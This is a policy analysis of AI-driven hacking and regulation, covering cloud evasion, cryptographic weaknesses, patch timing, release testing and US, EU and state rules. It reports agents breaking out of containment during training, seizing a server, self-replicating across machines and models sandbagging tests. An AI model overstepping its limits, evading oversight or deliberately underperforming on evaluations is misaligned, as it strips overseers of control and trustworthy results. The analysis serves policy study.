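The owner of a hijacked cloud account may notice the bill, and the provider may notice the spike in use. An attacker can avoid this by keeping each account's use low, but then needs more accounts for the same amount of computing. Renting legitimately is also difficult, because the larger cloud companies check payment details and a bank account must belong to a person or registered company. An AI agent might get past these obstacles with human help, but any helper could steal the money or go to the police.

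Providers can suspend an account once they know it is part of an attack, but detection may take time. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic took about ten days to detect the attackers and ban their accounts. Suspension works best early, when the operation depends on a few accounts. Once independent copies are running with several providers in different countries, each provider can stop only the copies on its own servers, and any copy that they all miss may be able to replace the others.

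Commercial limits on cloud use matter least for the military agents that Dubber and Lazar describe, because a government can pay to run the model in its own data centre, where no outside provider can suspend the account. Other countries would have to block the attacks at their own networks or persuade that government to stop.

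## How well secure systems hold, and the case for strict controls

When nobody can switch off an attacker's model, the target's own defences have to stop the attack. If ordinary precautions already do this, strict controls on AI are harder to justify.

### Three kinds of target

Ordinary internet-facing systems often have old flaws or exposed credentials, and nobody watches their logs closely. AI agents have broken into many of them, mostly through familiar weaknesses such as leaked keys. Several security companies have independently documented these break-ins, which makes them the best-supported part of the evidence. Even against these systems, most attempts may fail, judging by the VAPOR PANDA campaign.

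There is less evidence about systems whose owners install fixes promptly and respond to alerts. The closest cases are OpenAI's package server, which agents got through again after staff had rebuilt it, and Hugging Face, whose monitoring detected the July intrusion but didn't prevent the theft of private code.

Both targets could have been better defended. OpenAI's on-call staff had dismissed an earlier warning, and Hugging Face kept credentials for other systems on the machines that handled untrusted uploads. The attackers were also unusual, since few criminals can run hundreds of agents on an unreleased model. The reported data thefts from three US intelligence agencies would be a harder test of the defences, but their link to ARTEX is uncertain. There is no well-documented case yet of an AI agent defeating a full-time security team that was following good practice.

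There is no publicly documented AI-led breach of a system with no internet connection, partly because agents are badly suited to such targets. An agent carried in on a USB drive would lose contact with its model, and the machines inside probably couldn't run a copy. An attacker could more easily use AI to write ordinary malware in advance and have a person carry it in. Operators of such systems also rarely publicise break-ins, so the lack of public cases is only moderate evidence that isolation works.

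Isolation also fails when it is incomplete, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in their tests. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist quoted in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, expects nuclear facilities and similar sites to have more checks than most, but doubts that anyone can be certain they have enough.

### What AI has found in cryptography

Cryptography protects all three kinds of system. Encryption hides the credential in a command sent to the cloud, and a digital signature shows that a software update came from its real developer. An attacker who could break the underlying mathematics might read the credential or forge an update, even if the owner had installed every patch.

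AI models have begun to find weaknesses in this mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK is not a standard. The other attack works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

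On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two recent standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. One paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some related problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical because it would require a computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A panel of cryptographers called the attack's requirements "galactic" but expects someone to improve the attack soon (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*).

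More serious news came two days later, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately because AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said this discovery was different from the one in Anthropic's papers. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes it to unpublished advances at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official declined to name the companies.

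On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they had concluded that the recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA (2026) reported that the White House repeated this assessment on 3 December, after officials met AI companies.

The agencies haven't said which cryptography is affected, so outside experts have inferred it from the NSA's advice. The NSA told organisations to look for several kinds of algorithm, including every elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, but did not list RSA, an older and widely used system. The most detailed analysis is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* by Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. These curves secure most web connections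 that don't yet use post-quantum methods. He also thinks the attack runs on conventional computers, since the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier drew a similar conclusion. He later added in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a reliable source had told him P-256, the best-known of these curves, was broken. But cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness to read a message.

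P-256 should offer 128 bits of security, meaning the best attack takes about 2^128 steps. If a discovery reduced that to 100 bits, cryptographers would call P-256 broken, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. At 80 bits, it would need two weeks. Nobody has published the real figure, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) concedes that outsiders have only hints and second-hand reports.

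Valsorda notes that a threat could be immediate but not widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is planning for what it calls an "immediate but narrow threat" from well-resourced states. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These positions are compatible, because an algorithm can lose much of its safety margin before anyone uses the weakness against real traffic.

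The official assessment is therefore probably right for most organisations, but it is less reassuring for an embassy or a defence contractor. Outsiders can't check the assessment while the discovery is secret. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the head of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, as saying he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal".

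Encryption would survive even a serious break in these curves. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, argues that methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, which let strangers agree on a key, give a gifted mathematician more structure to exploit than shared-key ciphers do. Companies could fall back on shared keys, though this would be much less convenient. Criminals also have little reason to attack the mathematics when they can find a working cloud access key in public code.

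### The race between exploit and repair

A fix protects a system only after the owner installs it. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, when a patch also becomes available. Attackers can use the flaw from the day they have a working exploit until the day the owner installs the patch:

exposure = time to install the patch − time to build the exploit

If the owner installs the patch before attackers finish the exploit, the exposure is zero.

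| Time to install the patch | Exposure if the exploit takes 22 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 days | 29 days |
| 20 days | 0 days | 19 days |
| 2 days | 0 days | 1 day |

This is only an illustration. The 22 days come from a 2017 study in which the research organisation RAND measured how long developers typically took to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. Microsoft's recent figure of under 24 hours measures something different, so the two numbers don't show that the same job has become 22 times faster.

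Faster exploits make the biggest difference to fairly careful companies. A company that installs patches in 20 days would always have beaten the slower attackers, but it is exposed for 19 days to attackers who need only one day to build an exploit. Cutting that day to an hour would add less than a day of exposure, while the company could remove much more by installing patches sooner.

Exposure also does not always lead to a break-in. If an exposed system has a 1% chance of being broken into each day, the total chance is about 8% over 8 days and 25% over 29 days. Agents may raise the daily chance because they can try many more targets.

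Mozilla's experience shows how widely repair times vary. After a recent incident at eMudhra, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, Mozilla protected Firefox users within three hours of disclosure. It could do this alone by updating every browser. Post-quantum encryption requires changes to web servers as well as browsers, and Mozilla doesn't control the servers. Firefox has supported it since October 2024, but only 52% of the secure connections that Firefox starts use it.

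Some systems will take years to upgrade. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring any that can't be fixed at once. These measures help keep intruders out, but neither they nor later patches can protect encrypted traffic that has already been recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting such traffic now in the hope of reading it later.

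### The argument for strict controls

Strict controls here means binding limits on who may release, use or run the most capable AI systems. The case for them rests on five premises:

- AI agents are capable enough to do serious harm by hacking.
- Connecting them to the cloud gives that ability reach.
- Defences adapt too slowly to keep up.
- Developers can't be relied on to restrain themselves.
- Controls would work, at an acceptable cost.

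The argument needs all of them. If defences adapted quickly enough, for example, even very capable agents might not justify new law.

What AI systems can do, how far they can reach and how fast defenders respond are mainly questions of evidence, although words like "serious" and "too slowly" also reflect a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Evidence can also show how developers have behaved and whether a control works. But it can't by itself determine how far to trust a company when a mistake could do great harm, or how much people should give up to avoid a risk.

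### Capability and reach

The evidence that AI can hack poorly defended systems is strong, but it is weak for the best-defended ones. Some of what several sceptics told Transformer in 2025 is now out of date. Schneier said that early attempts to have AI break into a whole network had gone poorly, but Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's 32-step attack. John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that attacking the most important infrastructure would take a very high level of ability, and no public case yet contradicts him.

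Halstead also points out that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and that other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions. If AI produced only a few more attacks of that size, the harm would be serious but similar to what past attacks have caused.

Proponents of controls can answer that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited past losses, and that AI may end that shortage. An attacker also doesn't have to breach the best-defended company directly if it can compromise a supplier, as Storm-0940 did with ConnectWise. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't show how much more damage the worst attack would do.

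The boldest claims about how far AI attacks could spread are the weakest. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the botnet would break into machines, stay on them or escape the police.

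Johnson also quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves into the wild, because the machines that can run them exist essentially only in data centres. Air and colleagues got smaller open-weight models to spread between machines, but only along a path the researchers had prepared.

However, an agent can attack distant systems without moving its model, as OpenAI's agents did. The cases therefore support a more modest premise, that agents with internet access and stolen keys can attack many organisations at once from wherever their model runs. Regulators have reason to worry about such attacks, even if nobody has shown how an AI could take over the internet.

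### Defenders in the long run

Schneier expects AI's ability to find flaws to eventually favour defenders. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search the same software, but a defender who finds a flaw can fix it so that no attacker can exploit it. He imagines that, over ten years, the tools that turn source code into working programs could begin checking for flaws automatically, so that developers would fix them before release.

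Schneier's argument applies well to new software from companies that maintain it, but less well to older systems that nobody updates. It also covers only flaws in software. Better tools for programmers won't revoke a key that someone posted in a public discussion, though automated scanning for exposed keys would help.

Supporters of strict controls can accept Schneier's forecast and still want controls in the meantime. He told Transformer that "the interim is kind of scary". Neither side knows how long this period will last, so they disagree partly about whether to restrict AI now or put the same effort into repairing systems faster. If a control is justified by slow defence, lawmakers should review it as defences improve, and a permanent licensing system would need a different justification.

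### Whether known precautions are enough

Another group of experts thinks organisations already know how to manage the danger. Johnson quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse to argue about AI doom. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour.

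The incidents mostly support the case for strict controls. Revoking the leaked key in time would have stopped the five-minute theft, and roles with narrower permissions would have prevented most of the Storm-3168 deletions.

But none of these precautions is new, and the organisations hadn't taken them. OpenAI employs some of the people who know most about what its models can do, yet it gave thousands of agents a shared login. Even if precautions are good enough in theory, most organisations may leave them out because they cost money or slow down the work.

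This reply weakens the case for keeping capable models away from the public, since a well-run system could withstand attacks from many of their users, but it strengthens the case for requiring companies to run their systems well. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed drew a similar conclusion, criticising the companies' containment methods and the lack of federal oversight or truly independent review.

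Cryptography is an exception. A company can follow every established practice and still rely on an algorithm that has become weaker than anyone expected. Its security then depends on how soon whoever finds the weakness warns people and how quickly suppliers can replace the algorithm.

### How far developers restrain themselves

The way developers handled the cryptography discoveries is some of the best evidence for trusting them. The companies told the US government before any details became public. Anthropic also showed drafts of its lattice papers to outside cryptographers. According to a report in *The Information* that int08h quotes, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He worried that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

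CNA reports that the companies also agreed, under an accord with the Trump administration, to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, two days after learning that agents had taken control of its server. They can also point out that Chen's instruction binds only OpenAI's staff, and that he could withdraw it at any time. The White House statement, as CNA summarises it, includes deadlines but no penalty for missing them.

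Developers have shown that they can hold back, but verifying that they do is harder. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether researchers are following Chen's instruction, which the public learned about from a press report. A government that wants to rely on voluntary restraint needs some way to check that it is happening, and creating one is already a step towards regulation.

### Spread and cost

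Perhaps the most common practical objection is that hacking ability will spread regardless of the law. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. Schneier expects Chen's instruction to help only for "a few months, until the open-source models catch up". The US agencies also expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain advanced AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

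Proponents reply that a delay is worth having if defenders use it. Its value is close to zero if they carry on as before, and otherwise depends on what they have to repair. Four months would give a company that patches every 30 days time for four rounds of updates, and most companies could search their public code for exposed keys in a few weeks. Four months would help much less with upgrading encryption. Firefox's share of protected connections took about two years to reach 52%, and officials in the US and elsewhere are aiming to complete the upgrade by 2031.

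Controls can also hinder defenders, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack. Limits on cryptography research could do the same. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because surviving such attempts is the only reason to trust it more. If OpenAI stops looking for weaknesses, a less scrupulous group may find them first.

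Whether a control is worth its cost depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Suppose a rule lowered the yearly chance of an attack on the scale of NotPetya, with $10 billion of damage, by five percentage points. The rule would prevent an average loss of $500 million a year. If the worst attack could instead do $1 trillion of damage, the same reduction would be worth $50 billion a year. These results depend heavily on the assumed probability and damage, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

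Halstead reasons from past attacks, which have been costly but limited. Véliz objects that nobody has used language models in this way before, so there is no record to estimate the risk from. "We can't just wait for it to go wrong and then correct it," she told Transformer. People who share her fear of an unprecedented disaster can reasonably accept an expensive rule on incomplete evidence, while those who expect more attacks of the usual size would first want to see that the rule prevents them.

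## Testing and permission before a model is released

A rule is most likely to prevent an attack if it applies before attackers have the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back. Even a company that keeps its model on its own servers may need days to notice a criminal customer.

Pre-release rules usually rely on a capability threshold, a level of measured or suspected ability at which the developer must take extra precautions, such as adding stronger filters. One party defines the threshold, and the same party or another tests the model against it. In the strictest version, someone other than the developer can block the release.

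The threshold could be completing AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. A developer whose model did this might have to show that its filters stop customers from using the model for such attacks. An official, rather than the developer, would judge that evidence and could block the launch if it was unconvincing.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI applies thresholds like this to itself. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can use tools to build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human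 help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision, overseen by a board committee. The framework gives no outsider the power to block a release or fine the company. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

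In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the classification on 1 September, making Astra its first model at that level, and began giving selected customers access two days later. OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The Critical classification therefore led to tighter controls inside OpenAI before the launch and different levels of access afterwards, but not to a ban.

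Deciding when a model is Critical takes judgement, because both definitions refer to well-protected targets, while most published tests use networks that nobody defends. A model that completes such a test may be close to a threshold, but this doesn't prove it has crossed one. OpenAI was right to tighten its controls before it was sure, because the clearest proof would have been a successful attack on a well-protected system.

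### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The US government's scheme began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

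The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before its public launch. According to Mondaq (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access before public release.

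The order sets no penalty for not taking part, and it states that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order doesn't invoke any. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order still creates the main thing a mandatory scheme would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but institutionally significant.

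The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues, based on events that summer, that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

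Critics of the order had expected restrictions like those on Fable and GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued since the signing that the order created an involuntary approval system, and it treated the restrictions as confirmation.

These events show that the government can get a company to limit a launch without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because they all happened before the agencies finished it. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and the limits lasted less than two weeks. Still, a company that has just seen the public lose access to a competitor's best models can't easily treat a government request as optional.

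The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent assessments.

### The White House accord

Another American arrangement, an accord on AI safety, applies to the companies that have signed it, whatever their models can do. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord recommends internal controls against several dangers, including cyberattacks and unintended actions by models. It also recommends an internal team to monitor the controls, outside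 audits, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it says that "it may make sense to codify" the recommendations later.

In December the White House set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The January date is also a target, not a firm deadline, for the board committee's review. CNA reports that the companies must also announce by 31 December how they will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

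The controls on unexpected access address the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents more directly than a release test would, because they can apply to a model still in testing. Enforcement is the weak point, because each company hires its own auditor and would face embarrassment but no fine for ignoring the auditor's findings.

### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department and the NSA to write the rules for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also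 have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations. The main sanction MeriTalk describes is a blocked launch, and it mentions no fine.

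If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would prevent an overworked agency from blocking a model by not finishing its review, which is a common worry about licensing. But if the NSA had too few staff, a dangerous model could reach the public unreviewed. If six companies each submitted a new or modified model every two months, the NSA would have 36 reviews a year. About three would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about six if each took 60.

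The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill is one part of the Great American AI Act, a long draft they released in June, which is described in another briefing on Mondaq (2026) and in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

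Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, two other members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the penalties. Anthropic has also written a bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes, citing a report by Politico.

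| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Planned release or substantial modification of a covered model | The NSA | No deployment until the developer follows the recommendations |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Building advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Independent auditors, twice a year | Up to $1 million a day |
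| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown order; up to $20 million per violation |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspension of the model |

Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for cyberattacks. NotPetya would easily meet it, but most other very large attacks on record would not. The risk must also be imminent, which is hard to show for a model that nobody has used yet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One advantage of the draft is that a company would get a hearing before a judge, which the administration's current arrangements don't clearly offer.

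### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Its model rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate other models with comparable abilities.

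A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit, or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act contains no threshold for hacking ability, but a code of practice, completed by independent experts in July 2025, lists cyber offence among four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence here means enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automating the search for flaws or lowering the skill an attacker needs.

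Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and states which it will accept. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, and it normally has to let independent evaluators test it. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

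Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

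This approach avoids the delay of a licence, but the Commission may step in only after people are using the model. That could work for a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can add filters or close access within hours. It would do much less for an open-weight model, since a recall order can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

### State laws

Three American states have laws on advanced models, and each uses the amount of computing to decide which models it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers must publish their plans for managing risk and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general enforces the law. In September,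 Governor Gavin Newsom issued a further order on independent oversight, which also told officials to explore a way of shutting AI systems down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets broadly similar duties. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California and New York rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. Mondaq describes Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of advanced models. The act's disclosure duties also start on 1 January 2027.

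Even annual audits may be too infrequent. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete grows almost sixfold between annual audits, and would grow about 2.4-fold between audits held every six months. An auditor can still check whether a company follows its own procedures, which change more slowly than its models.

Computing limits have the advantage that a company knows in advance whether a law will cover it. They are a poor guide to hacking ability, though. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need:

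6 × (27 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24

That is less than half the EU's limit and about a twentieth of California's. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from country to country in Palisade's experiment, has about that many parameters. It was hardly a frontier model, and a law based only on computing power could miss a small model that is good at one dangerous task.

Congress may also override the state laws. The Great American AI Act would suspend state rules on model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI risks cross state lines and that people's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. Mondaq reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the original draft. Anthropic's draft would also replace some state laws, although the company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law".

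### Models that never leave the company

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule triggered by release would not have applied to it. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask about a model under development, but the 30 days of government access depend on a plan to share the model with others. The American AI Security Act would start its review before release or deployment, so its effect on internal models would depend on whether "deployment" includes a company's own use.

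OpenAI's own framework had a similar weakness. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September, two months after the attack.

The EU's AI Act could be clearer about models used only inside a company. A recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, under certain conditions, but then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. California addresses internal use more directly. Large developers there must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. This would give officials some warning, but only about dangers the company had recognised. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw the agents' message board in May but didn't understand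 its significance.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that companies' voluntary reports have proven insufficient and calls for "greater visibility into internal deployments". One way to provide it would be to test models at the end of training rather than at release, but that would have been too late in OpenAI's case, because the agents began exploiting the package server during training.

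Requiring permission for every internal model would also be impractical, since a developer may train many experimental versions in a month. A standing rule on containment would work better. For example, it could require a developer to check outbound connections before any test of hacking ability, and to stop the test when agents gain administrator access to a shared server. Such a rule could have applied to OpenAI on 5 July, three days before the agents got back onto the internet.

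### What a test can miss

A release rule also depends on tests that detect what the model can do. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate at completing a network attack. A model exactly at that threshold would fail all ten attempts in a ten-attempt test, and so pass as safe, about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With 30 attempts, the chance that it passes falls to about 4%. The extra attempts cost little compared with a serious attack.

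The time and computing power that evaluators allow matter just as much. Mythos Preview did better in longer ExploitGym runs, which suggests that an attacker who uses more of either than the evaluators did may get more out of the same model. A model could also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, a choice that was decisive for GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym. Testing without safeguards measures what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards, while testing with them is closer to what an ordinary customer gets. A regulator needs both results, but neither is final. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models, for example, followed a report, made after their release, of a way around their safeguards.

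A model can also improve after it passes, as Mythos Preview seems to have done between AISI's tests while keeping the same name. The American AI Security Act requires a new review after a "substantial" modification, but someone would have to decide which changes count. Better agent software can make a model more capable without changing the model, so a rule that covers only changes to the model would miss some of the gains.

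Most of these problems make models look weaker than they are, so it makes sense to set the threshold below the level that regulators fear. However, this means some harmless models will face extra checks.

### Thresholds that nobody outside can see

The government has reasons to keep its benchmark classified. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, which makes the model's later scores on them meaningless, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. The government may also be the only body able to test a model against some kinds of target. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

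But a developer can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, or show that officials applied it wrongly. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Competitors and the public can't check whether two similar models got the same treatment.

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It argues that while the rules are secret, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving a rival's. The examples are hypothetical, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts, and possibly a power for Congress to overturn the restriction.

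Much of this conflict seems avoidable. A government could publish the definition of the threshold, the procedure and the reasons for each decision, and keep only the test tasks secret, as examination boards publish a syllabus but not the questions. If the reasons were sensitive, a judge with security clearance could review them in private.

### Voluntary or binding

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can start quickly and change as models change. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to build a testing scheme, while Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October. Officials can update a classified benchmark without new legislation, whereas a fixed training compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, may be out of date within a few years.

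Mandatory review would also slow developers down. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the best models' hacking horizon grows by about 16% in 30 days and 56% in 90, so a long review could let competitors overtake a model before its launch. Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. That risk seems modest for a single 30-day review, which a company can plan for, but greater for restrictions of unknown length.

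Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues for binding rules because he says a voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). A company can leave when staying in becomes expensive, and the least careful developer has the most reason not to join. Competition weakens even sincere promises, as the clause in OpenAI's framework about less careful rivals shows. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues.

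Binding rules can also protect companies. Lau and colleagues report that the June export controls led a legal technology firm to sue and members of both parties to demand an explanation of the controls' legal basis. A statute could specify in advance what officials may restrict, for how long, and how a developer can appeal. The administration has already shown that it will restrict a launch when it is worried enough, so without a licensing law, it may restrict launches by request, with fewer protections for everyone involved. Even people who want the government to use such rules rarely therefore have a good reason to want Congress to write them down.

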